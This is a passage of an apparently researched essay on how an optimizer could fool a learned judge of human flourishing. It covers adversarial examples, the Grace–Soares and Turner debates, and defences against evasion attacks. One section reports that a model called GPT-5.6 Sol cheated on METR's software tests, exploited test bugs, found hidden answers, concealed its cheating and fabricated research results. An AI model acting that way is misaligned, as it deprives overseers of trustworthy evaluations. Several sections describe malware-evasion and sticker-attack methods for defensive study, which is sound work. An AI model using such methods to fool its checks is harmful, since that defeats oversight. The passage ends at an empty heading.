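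Real improvements can be reused as well. A new treatment for back pain takes years to develop and then helps millions of people. If development accounts for 40 of the 100 units that real improvement costs, treating *N* people costs 60 + 40/*N* per person, which is less than forgery for any *N*. The gap shrinks as *N* grows, though, so in a large population the choice would depend on whether the treatment or the false signs cost less to deliver.

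Repetition can also expose copied forgeries. If a thousand people's diaries recorded the same dinners, an evaluator that compared them could flag the match, though one that scored each person separately would miss it. To get past the first kind of evaluator, the optimizer would have to vary the copies, and if that cost more than 40 per person, forgery would again cost more than the original 100 for real improvement.

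A more serious difficulty is that an optimizer that controls the whole scene may be able to produce all the signs through a single cause, instead of forging them one by one. For example, residents of an institution who fear punishment if they seem unhappy will smile, keep their rooms tidy, turn up to activities and tell a survey that they are satisfied. Each person also keeps their own behavior and answers consistent, so the 190 pairs require nothing more from the optimizer. If the threat takes 20 units per person, that is far less than either 155 or 100. Records from before the threat, or from outside the institution, might still expose the deception.

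Some people's lives are also harder to improve than others. Helping somebody who needs a better job might take 30 units, and helping somebody in constant pain might take 400. If forging a life takes 155 units, an optimizer would help the first person and forge the second person's life. Some losses, such as the death of a child, may be impossible to repair. The worst-off people would therefore be the most likely to end up with counterfeit lives. They are also the people whose satisfaction Pataranutaporn and colleagues found hardest to predict.

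### Reading a face and judging a life

People rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a human face, so a face detector has reliable labels to learn from. People are less reliable at judging what the face expresses. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, adults correctly label about 80% of the photographs in a standard test of six emotions.

Everyday faces may be harder still. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and disputed the common assumption that people's emotional states can be readily inferred from their facial movements. According to a summary by APS, the psychological association that published the review, typical studies fail to capture how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life. A recognizer of the kind Hibbard proposed in 2001 could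 therefore pass such studies and still misread ordinary people, even when nobody is trying to fool it.

Happiness seems to be one of the easier emotions to recognise from a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. The actors used varied expressions for most of them, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific ones. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, based on 45,231 videos of people's reactions. So faces carry information about feelings, but a good life involves much more than a happy moment.

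In the study of actors, people judged the same faces differently when they also read the scenario. An optimizer that controls the scene could therefore change how people label an expression by changing the surroundings, without touching the face. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* reports that people's expressions change when they have an audience, so cameras may also change expressions if people treat them as an audience.

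A label for a whole life also can't be checked against any measurement. Pataranutaporn and colleagues relied on people's own answers, but they note that people tire of surveys and give answers that sound acceptable. In their data, people with similar income, health, employment and education gave very different answers depending on where they lived, with country effects ranging from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. Some of this gap may come from real differences in how people live and some from how they use a ten-point scale, and the survey alone can't separate the two.

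The language models mostly missed these differences, and their country effects stayed within about half a point of zero. Whether that is an error depends on what the evaluator is supposed to measure. The models underrate Mexicans if Mexicans really live better than their incomes suggest, but may be closer to the truth than the survey if Mexicans simply choose higher numbers.

More labels would average out random errors, but not errors that labellers share. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* cites research in which a language-model judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. That result may reflect how often people disagree as much as how accurate the judge is.

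Lives vary in many more ways than objects do, so labelled lives are also sparse and an evaluator has to extrapolate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how language models extrapolate by giving them fabricated research papers about invented influences on life satisfaction, such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. The papers claimed that one influence raised satisfaction and another lowered it. The researchers then asked about situations that the papers hadn't mentioned, with wording that fell between the two. Three of the four models made predictions that shifted smoothly with the wording and reversed when the papers swapped the two effects, while Claude's predictions barely moved. Extrapolating from similar wording is reasonable when similar words describe similar lives, but an optimizer could look for cases where they don't.

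### Genuine lives with the wrong score

An optimizer may not need counterfeit signs, as with the evaluator that ignored friendship. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared how strongly each characteristic predicted people's own answers with how strongly it affected the models' predictions. Education had little connection with satisfaction in the survey once they accounted for income, marriage and work, but three of the four models gave it a strong positive effect. All four gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives. The researchers suspect that the models were repeating common ways of writing about success, which emphasize education.

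Suppose a government used such a model to choose policies. It could raise the average score by keeping people in education for longer and assigning them to suitable jobs, which would reduce their freedom to choose. The survey shows only that freedom and satisfaction are correlated, so it cannot prove that these people would be less satisfied. But if they were, the evaluator would tend to overrate their lives. Checking the signs against each other would not reveal the error, because the degrees and jobs would be genuine and the records would agree.

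## Would a capable AI search for such states and prefer them?

An evaluator that overrates education and underrates freedom does no harm until a system acts on its scores. The amount of harm then depends on how hard the system searches and whether the highest-scoring states are good. People have argued about this largely by analogy with pictures of faces.

### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

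Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, so that leaving a single component of it out of an AI's goals could make the future nearly worthless. His example was boredom, without which an AI might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet networks that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. Almost all the portraits on a website of generated faces looked normal to her, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She thinks a child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system learning from many examples makes much smaller errors. She adds that small errors may be tolerable, because people's values also differ.

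Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that an AI can know what a face is and still produce something inhuman when asked for the most face-like image possible. Other readers thought this confused two kinds of network. The portraits came from a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures. During training, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. Afterwards people use only the generator, and nobody searches for the picture that the discriminator rates highest. Setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary face.

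Each side correctly describes the network it has in mind, but they disagree about which network a planning AI resembles. A learned evaluator of flourishing does the discriminator's job, because it only scores what it receives. One of Soares's defenders compared the planner to someone who wants to write a very good essay, and who needs a reliable way to tell which essays are good but has little use for the most typical one. Similarly, an AI that is supposed to make lives better than they are now has to look beyond typical lives.

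One of Grace's defenders proposed combining a generative model, which would suggest realistic futures, with an evaluator that would steer it towards the better ones, much as some image generators follow a prompt. The other side answered that the protection comes from staying close to what is typical, which limits what the plan can achieve. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when a face classifier steered it. Neither side tested this. A future in which people live much better than anyone has before would likewise be missing from the training data.

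Luo and colleagues' formula for the drawer robot shows how steering changes the outcome. It multiplies each plan's original probability by *e*^(*V*/*β*), where a smaller *β* means a weaker pull towards typical plans. In a simple example, one typical plan in a million leads to a fooling state, and these plans score exactly 1 point more than all the others, which have the same score as each other.

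| *β* | Factor by which steering favours a fooling plan | Share of chosen plans that lead to a fooling state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The planner behaves like Grace's generator under gentle steering and like Soares's maximizer under strong steering, and the change happens over a narrow range. Tests at *β* = 0.1 would look fairly reassuring, but halving *β* would make nearly every plan bad.

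The generator's success also depended on a discriminator that kept learning. One reader predicted that the portraits would turn strange if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The closest thing to a test of this is the work on robots that exploited learned rewards, where freezing the classifier often gave poor results.

Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his view, objected to the comparison for a different reason. People recognize faces almost perfectly, so they can check the portraits at a glance, but they are much worse at recognizing good states of the world. A plan could therefore look excellent to people and to a model that learned from them, and still be terrible.

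### The best of many candidates

The strength of selection matters even for a planner that draws typical plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If a fraction *p* of the candidates are fooling states that outscore everything else, the best of *N* candidates is a fooling state with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is one in a million, the chance that a search turns up a fooling state is 0.1% with a thousand candidates, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. The evaluator is the same in all three cases. Someone who examined the winners of a thousand separate searches, each with a thousand candidates, would expect to find about one fooling state and might take it for a fluke.

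The result depends heavily on the assumption that fooling states outscore everything else. If one candidate in 100,000 is instead a really good life that scores higher than any fooling state, the probability that a fooling state wins peaks at about 3.5%, with roughly 100,000 candidates, and falls to 0.003% with a million. Beyond that peak, a longer search makes the outcome safer because it is almost certain to find one of the really good lives.

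A fooling state can mislead a search far more than ordinary inaccuracy does. If the score is the true worth plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of a thousand candidates has an average true worth of about 2.3, and the best of a million about 3.4. On average, half of the winner's score comes from error, but its true worth still rises as the search covers more candidates. If one candidate in a million instead has a true worth of −5 and an error of 20, its score of 15 beats every ordinary candidate, and a search through ten million will almost always choose such a candidate. Measuring the evaluator's average error would be very unlikely to expose the problem, because such rare candidates hardly change the average.

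An evaluator can also go wrong by leaving something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which an optimizer with limited resources maximizes a score that counts only some of the things that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that everything the score omits ends up at its lowest possible value, because moving resources from something outside the score to something inside it always raises the score.

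That does not always make the outcome worse than the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, the true worth is *x* + *y*, where *x* might be happiness and *y* beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), for a true worth of about 6.64. Maximizing a score that counts only happiness leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a true worth of 4.25. This is a loss for a society that starts with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each. The loss is limited because beauty cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, the same search would end with a true worth of about −5.7.

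Neth also gives a case in which the incomplete score does no harm. The true worth is *x* + 2*y*, a unit of either feature takes the same resources, and the score counts only *y*. Since *y* gives twice the benefit for the same resources, putting everything into it is the right choice anyway. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that ignored friendship would be most dangerous if friendship mattered a great deal, used resources that could otherwise raise the score, and could decline a lot. The model leaves out uncertainty about the results of actions and doesn't show how quickly the harm would appear.

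When effort counts against a plan, the preference also depends on how much effort it takes to produce the fooling state. An optimizer might find a fooling state that scores slightly higher than a good life and still choose the good life because it takes less effort to bring about.

### Searching in a model of the world

An attacker who changes pixels has two advantages that a physical optimizer lacks. It can compute from the network's weights how each pixel affects the score, and it can test a changed image at almost no cost. For an optimizer that chooses actions *a*, the effect on the score passes through the state of the world and then through the observation:

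∂*V*/∂*a* = ∂*V*/∂*o* · ∂*o*/∂*s* · ∂*s*/∂*a*

Anyone with the evaluator's weights can compute ∂*V*/∂*o*, the effect of the observation on the score. Graphics software can estimate ∂*o*/∂*s*, how the camera recordings change when the scene changes. The hard part is ∂*s*/∂*a*, how people and things respond to an action. Without a formula for this, the optimizer has to change one action at a time and watch the score. With 100 adjustable actions, a single estimate of the best direction takes 101 trials, or more than eight years at one trial a month.

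Random trials are also slow to find fooling states when those states are rare. An optimizer that tried one plan in each of ten households every month would test 120 plans a year. If one plan in a million led to a fooling state, the optimizer's chance of finding such a state in a year would be 0.012%.

A world model, which is a program or trained network that predicts what will happen after an action, removes much of this difficulty. If it is a neural network, the optimizer can calculate an approximate ∂*s*/∂*a* directly and improve all 100 actions at once. Even without that calculation, a model that evaluated 1,000 plans a second would evaluate a million in 17 minutes and ten million in less than three hours.

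The predictions will contain errors, and a search for high scores tends to find those as well. For example, the model might wrongly predict that moving a family to a certain town would make them look delighted. If the optimizer carried out the plan, the family would not look delighted, and the evaluator would give a low score. The family might be worse off, but they would not be in a fooling state. If the model correctly predicted that a sedative would make them look delighted, carrying out that plan would produce the high score the optimizer expected. Trying plans in the world therefore weeds out false predictions but not the evaluator's own errors.

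This reduces the protection that comes from poor simulations. If each promising plan had only a 10% chance of working in reality, an optimizer that tried 20 of them would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked, assuming independent outcomes. It could try them on 20 households at the same time. Better world models would raise the 10%, but they would also help the optimizer find real improvements. Better prediction favours fooling states if they already occupy the top of the scale, but otherwise its overall effect isn't obvious.

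### Changing what the search can vary

Experiments can test the part of Soares's claim about what a high-scoring image looks like. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images that CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, would match to a written description. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Adjusting the pixels directly produced the noise-like patterns typical of adversarial examples. Averaging over several CLIP models and over shifted, noisy copies of the image added some structure but did not make a coherent picture.

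They then described the image differently. Instead of treating each pixel as a separate number, they added together components of increasing resolution, from a single block of colour covering the whole image up to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels:

*I* = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ *P*ᵣ )

Here *P*ᵣ is the component with *r* × *r* blocks, enlarged to full size, and the tanh function keeps the brightness within the permitted range. The search adjusted all the components together for 100 steps, still averaging over shifted and noisy copies. It produced recognizable pictures of, for example, Cambridge on a winter night and a volcanic eruption in Iceland. Neither CLIP nor anything else in the process had been trained to generate images.

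Some arithmetic suggests why this works. In one example, lightening any of 100 neighbouring pixels would raise the score equally. In one step, each pixel's own component changes by 1 unit. The component for a block covering all 100 pixels changes by the sum of their effects, which is 100, so each pixel becomes lighter by 101. If lightening raises the score at half of the pixels and darkening raises it at the other half, the effects on the block cancel, and each pixel changes by only 1. The search can therefore still reach every image, but it moves much faster towards broad patterns than towards fine ones.

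A physical optimizer is also restricted to changes that affect many pixels together, such as moving a lamp, so it may be more likely to arrive at recognizable scenes than at noise. This counts against the idea that maximizing a learned score must lead to something alien. But Fort and Whitaker's search ran for only 100 steps and did not find the highest-scoring images possible. They describe the images that fit a given score as a mixture of recognizable pictures and noise. Their method changes which of these the search finds, but it does not change CLIP. They also note that small, targeted changes still fool large models, and that nobody has found a remedy that works at scale.

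One detail of their method suggests what the remaining errors might look like in the world. The search tended to write the requested content into the picture as words, so they subtracted a score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to prevent this. Anyone can create the same error physically by putting up a sign, which requires no unusual pattern of pixels. A recognizable scene is an even weaker guarantee for an evaluator of flourishing. A picture of a volcano only has to look like a volcano, but a room full of convincing mannequins can look like a happy party when nobody in it is happy.

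### Pursuing a score or pursuing what it measures

A capable AI might not search for the highest score. Grace points out that exact maximization takes more computation than any real system has, so real systems only approximate it, to varying degrees. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to make it count as tidy. Users would also have a reason to avoid stronger maximizers if these kept producing unwelcome results. This incentive is strongest for harms that users notice, and a state that fooled the evaluator might also satisfy them for some time.

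Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that engineers should abandon designs in which one part of an AI system proposes plans and is motivated to get high marks from another part that grades them. If the proposer aims only for a high grade, it has an incentive to look for plans that the grader overrates, so the two parts work against each other. Turner was about 95% confident that people would fail to train a grader that could withstand a proposer of comparable intelligence.

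Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about her judgement that he is working hard. If he cares about her judgement, he gains by deceiving her. If he cares about working hard, he may notice that chatting about video games distracts him in class and walk away from his friends because he wants to learn. He still judges his plans, but he does not search for the plan that would get the highest judgement. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans himself, and he expects a reflective agent to avoid ways of thinking that would probably mislead it.

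Turner distinguishes this from using grades in training, where a grade can shape what a system learns to do without becoming its goal. The distinction is sound, but it offers less protection than it may seem to, because a training algorithm that reinforces high scores is itself optimizing for them. Training could make the drawer robot's mistake more common even if the robot had no aim of deceiving its reward model.

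Critics of Turner's argument replied that instilling values directly has much the same problem, because the designers still have to make the AI's concepts match their own, and the AI can still find cases where the two differ. One critic imagined an AI that values diamonds and discovers a cheaper manufacturing process that adds a few impurities. The AI has to decide whether the product is still diamond, and it may reach an answer that its designers would reject. It would then fill its factories with material they don't consider diamond while sincerely pursuing its goal.

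Turner's side answered that an AI that values diamonds directly has no particular reason to seek out such states. It would rather keep its concept of diamonds intact, so it might choose a process that raises no doubts. The critic accepted that the designs differ, but doubted that this makes direct values the better choice. A grader also lets people postpone some decisions about what they want, whereas someone who instills values must make them during training. Another critic asked how the mother is supposed to make her son care about hard work.

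Others worried that avoiding maximization might be impractical. If searching for high-scoring plans makes an AI more effective, somebody will probably build one that does it, and the more cautious design could lose out to it. Turner thinks the reverse is more likely, since a maximizer has to spend effort defending its own judgement against the plans it generates. One critic pointed to cults and destructive ideologies as evidence that even people, who consider few plans, come up with ideas that defeat their own judgement. Turner replied that other people usually promote such ideas deliberately, but conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

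If one candidate state in a million fools the evaluator, a system that considers three candidates per decision has a 0.0003% chance of going wrong each time. Over a million decisions, the chance of at least one error rises to 95%, but we would expect only about three bad decisions. A maximizer that considered ten million candidates per decision would go wrong almost every time. Turner's preferred design could therefore prevent a great deal of harm even if it shares the evaluator's errors. This advantage shrinks if the system repeats whatever has worked before, because it could then repeat a single error many times.

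The critics' point is strongest where it is unclear what flourishing is. An AI that valued good lives, but had learned that contentment is most of what makes them good, might put a drug in the water supply without trying to fool anybody. If it had also learned that a good life needs somebody to live it, it would be much less likely to build mannequins.

### Cheating on software tasks

At least one capable AI system takes routes to success that its testers have ruled out. In June 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication, and that requirement gives no reason to think the report exaggerates the problem.

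GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in METR's tests that the main result is almost meaningless. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate could exceed 270 hours, about 24 times as long, depending on how METR treated those runs. The Decoder also reports that the model exploited bugs in the testing software, found hidden answers, and tried to conceal what it had done. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

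This makes it harder to argue that a capable AI would do what people meant because it would understand what they meant. But METR's tasks were entirely digital, so the model could try things quickly and easily, and exploiting a bug in the test is closer to falsification than to a fooling state. The results do not show how often the same system would mislead a learned evaluator by rearranging real things, or whether it would do so when honest work would score just as high. The attempts to hide the cheating are relevant to both digital and physical settings, because people can correct an evaluator only if they find out which of its high scores were false.

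### Whether greater capacity removes the errors

The dispute about how AIs search would matter less if better evaluators had no serious errors to find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about this. Yudkowsky expected models trained by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but for which the model gives the wrong answer. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also doubted that researchers would have a competitive method without such errors by the time somebody tried to build a general AI, although he would have supported giving Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars to look for one.

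Christiano guessed that the errors come from too little capacity and data. Classifying every slightly altered version of an image correctly is harder than classifying most images correctly, so it must require a larger network. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Some later results favour Christiano. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained against adversarial examples. Its accuracy held up until the permitted changes were large enough to visibly alter the digit, for instance by deleting part of the loop of a 9 so that it resembled a 4 or a 7. Defending against altered images generally took a larger network than classifying ordinary ones. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, changes designed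 against robust classifiers also altered what people saw, and the essay treats this as a further sign that the errors can be removed. But it adds that Madry's classifiers remained vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

The evidence from larger systems is less favourable. Fort and Whitaker reported in 2025 that scale had not fulfilled early hopes, and the Go-playing transformer became more vulnerable to one attack as further training made it stronger at ordinary play. These results don't refute Christiano's prediction, which was about adversarial training with enough capacity and data. Nobody has established how much would be enough.

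In the selection formula, a planning AI's chance of choosing a fooling state depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *N*. If a better evaluator makes fooling states ten times rarer but the planner considers ten times as many candidates, it is about as likely to choose one as before. The same advances in computing could produce both changes. Christiano's view is reassuring only if *p* falls faster than *N* rises, or if the remaining errors no longer outscore good lives.

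## What makes a learned judge harder to fool through the world?

Training the evaluator on examples of fooling states, with the correct scores, can make such states rarer. To do this, engineers have to know which states an optimizer could bring about. Possible changes to an image are easy to describe, since an attacker can set every pixel independently and researchers only have to choose a limit on the size of the change. Actions in the world have no such simple description. Researchers who study malicious software face a smaller version of the same difficulty, because an altered program still has to run.

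### Changes to the input and changes to the program

Many malware detectors convert a program into a list of features before classifying it. For a phone app, one feature might be 1 if the app requests a certain permission and 0 otherwise. An attacker can calculate which ones and zeros would make the detector pass a malicious app, but there may be no working app with that list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changes to the list (the feature space) from changes to the program (the problem space). In the notation used here, the program is the state *s* and the list is the observation *o(s)*.

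They set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, and might be able to add code but not delete it. The altered program must still do its harm. It must look genuine to a person who inspects it, and it must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these conditions usually alters other features as well, because new code brings along whatever it needs to work. If the attacker wants to change the features *x* by *δ*, the real program's features end up at *x* + *δ* + *η*, where the side effects *η* can push the score either way.

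Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a realistic attack exists only if some change to the features, within the limits that real programs obey, also fools the detector. By the same logic, if an evaluator makes no serious errors on a large, easily described set of inputs, it makes none on any subset, so a defender doesn't have to work out exactly what physics allows. But the large set must contain every input the optimizer can produce, and limiting the size of the change does not ensure that.

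Their test on Android apps shows why. They cut pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs. The attacker knew how both of the targeted detectors worked. Every altered app that the software tools managed to build got past the detector it was aimed at, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. One detector had a defence that forced the attacker to change more features, but this added little difficulty because one piece of transplanted code can change many features together. Cleaning a flat similarly changes many features of a photograph of it at once.

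### Features that an attacker has to keep

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether training a detector against altered feature lists protects it from altered files. They used malicious PDFs and an attack program called EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file. EvadeML runs each new version in a sealed test environment to check that the file still does harm, and favours versions that the detector rates as harmless. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files the detectors still caught after this attack.

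| What the detector trained on | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files only | 16 | 2 |
| Altered feature lists | 62 | 70 |
| Altered feature lists, with conserved features held fixed | 87 | 100 |
| Files altered by EvadeML | 96 | 98 |

A conserved feature is one that the attacker cannot change on its own without disabling the attack. An example is the part of a PDF that runs a script when somebody opens the file. SL2013 uses 6,087 features, and Tong and colleagues found that only eight of them were conserved. To generate the altered lists in the third row, they minimized

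*f*(*x*) + *λ* · *c*(*x*_M, *x*), with *x*ᵢ = *x*_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature *i*

where *x*_M is the feature list of the original malicious file, *f* is how malicious the detector rates the altered list *x*, *c* measures the distance between the two lists, and *λ* sets how much that distance counts. Training examples made this way leave the conserved features alone, so the detector learns that it can rely on them.

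Ordinary statistics don't reliably identify the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues had a standard method choose eight useful features, only three were conserved. Harmless files can also contain conserved features, and some features that correlate closely with malware, such as whether the file names an author, are trivial to change.

The detectors trained on EvadeML's files caught nearly everything EvadeML produced, but in most cases they caught nothing from a different attack program, MalGAN. Detectors trained with conserved features caught everything. An approximate description of what attackers cannot do therefore gave better protection than exact knowledge of one attack.

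Conserved features are not enough alone. In another test, Tong and colleagues rewrote certain names inside the PDFs in a numerical code that a third detector did not decode, so it missed scripts that were still there. A version of the detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while a version trained on all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed, caught 98%.

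For an evaluator of flourishing, a conserved feature would be evidence of a bad life that an optimizer cannot remove without making the life better. A starving person's low body weight comes close, because raising it takes food. When somebody is held in a building, a locked door is not a conserved feature, because the optimizer could unlock it and post a guard outside the camera's view. Evidence of captivity would still exist, as the scripts did in the rewritten PDFs, but the evaluator would not receive it.

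Such features are easier to find for bodily needs than for the rest of a good life. An optimizer can hire company for a lonely person or hide despair with a drug. It is also much harder to establish that a feature is conserved in a person's life than in a PDF. A researcher can remove one object from a PDF, run the file and see within minutes whether it still does harm, but can't rerun a person's life with one circumstance removed.

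### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training turns a description of the permitted changes into a defence. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual objective, which is to find the weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of *E*[ max over *δ* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

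Here *f*_θ is the model with weights *θ*, *L* measures how wrong its answer is, *y* is the correct label, and Δ(*x*) is again the set of permitted changes. This is a minimax problem. The inner part finds the permitted change that raises *L* the most for the current model, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower *L* under that change. Training alternates between the two.

Suppose a learned judge scores scenes using a coarse input that is 1 in good scenes and −1 in bad ones, and a fine input that is 0.01 in good scenes and −0.01 in bad ones. An attacker can shift each input by 0.02. Ordinary training adds weight to the fine input because each unit of weight raises the score of an unaltered good scene by 0.01. Adversarial training removes that weight because the attacker can lower the score by 0.02 per unit, for a net loss of 0.01. It keeps the weight on the coarse input because each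 unit still adds 0.98 after the worst shift.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in a deep network, so researchers approximate it with an attack of about ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. The training also does nothing to protect against changes outside Δ(*x*).

### Patches on signs and faces

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, measured how much this matters for stickers on stop signs. They compared ordinary training with three defences. One was adversarial training on small changes to every pixel. Another was randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. The third was their own method, which trains the classifier on images with adversarial patches. To make a patch, it tries a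 grey rectangle at different places in the image, keeps the place that most increases the classifier's error, and then fills the rectangle with the most damaging pattern it can find.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary signs of all kinds | Accuracy on stop signs under the strongest sticker attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25% |
| Training on small pixel changes | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
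| Training on patches | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Wu and colleagues edited the stickers into 40 digital photographs instead of printing them. They regard the results as a lower limit on robustness, because a real sticker also has to work from several angles. Patch training somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, but a slightly different version scored 95.8% on those signs and 84% under attack.

The stickers were not single rectangles, and patch training also protected well against patterned spectacle frames in a face-recognition test. The defender therefore needed to know only that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can cover just a small part of the scene, and did not have to predict the exact shape of the attack.

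Training a classifier against the wrong kind of change could make it less accurate under attack than leaving it undefended. When a patch covered 5% of a face image, the undefended classifier was right 80.7% of the time, and the one trained on small pixel changes was right 48.3%. Training on rectangular patches helped, but the protection weakened as the attacker's patch grew. One version, trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the image, stayed above 97% accuracy until the attacker's patch covered 15%. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% at 20% coverage and 24.2% at 25%.

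Engineers could similarly train an evaluator of flourishing on records of bad lives in which somebody has staged one room, one week or one friendship to look good. The evaluator would learn to give a high score only when the rest of the record supports it. This would help against an optimizer that controls a small part of somebody's life, but it would probably fail against one that controls most of it, as in the institution whose residents fear punishment if they seem unhappy.

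### How robust image classifiers have become

The standard test uses CIFAR-10 and lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, about three percentage points more than the previous record. Their classifier got 93.7% of unaltered images right.

They also trained many networks of different sizes to estimate what more computing power and data would achieve. Their curves level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They conclude that better training methods are necessary, since greater scale alone is impractical.

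To find out why the curves level off below 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best classifier. They judged 727 invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original subject. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to where the curves level off.

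Three researchers are a small sample, and they were testing their own explanation. Still, the result suggests that part of the remaining error comes from invalid images in the test. Without those images, the classifier still scores only 79.5%, compared with about 96.5% for people. The invalid images also show that an image may no longer fit its label after each pixel value changes by about 3%, although adversarial training assumes that the label stays correct under every permitted change.

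For a while, a different approach seemed to do as well without adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, partly to imitate the jitter of human eyes. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog. They therefore took predictions from several layers and combined them with a rule that ignores the most extreme ones, so that a large error in one layer could not determine the answer. They reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With some adversarial training added, the figures rose to 78% and 51%.

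Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the version without adversarial training from its published code and attacked it more carefully. Its scores fell from 62% to 11% and from 48% to 14%, compared with the original attacks. These are corrected figures. The first version of the report exaggerated the damage because a programming error, which Fort found, allowed changes up to ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues did not test the version with adversarial training, which was not public.

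The original attacks had failed because they follow the slope of the network's score. The random noise and the voting rule made that slope so jagged that the attacks got stuck, although small changes to the input would have fooled the network. Zhang and colleagues replaced the voting rule with a plain average, took the mean over many random draws of the noise, and found changes that fooled this smoother network. Most of those changes also fooled the real one. An evaluator of flourishing could likewise pass every test its makers ran and then fail against an optimizer that searched differently.

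Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that attacks on their network tended to produce recognizable objects, as attacks on robust networks do. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on a fragile network can produce them too. The recognizable pictures that Fort and Whitaker obtained from CLIP are therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to fool.

According to Zhang and colleagues, every empirical defence except adversarial training has eventually been broken. The accuracy figures are from 2024, and newer classifiers may have improved on them, but the problem was still open in March 2026, judging by the title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Classifying tiny pictures into ten classes, with pixel changes limited to 8 out of 255, is a very easy case compared with anything an optimizer could do to a household.

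### Unknown changes and unknown labels

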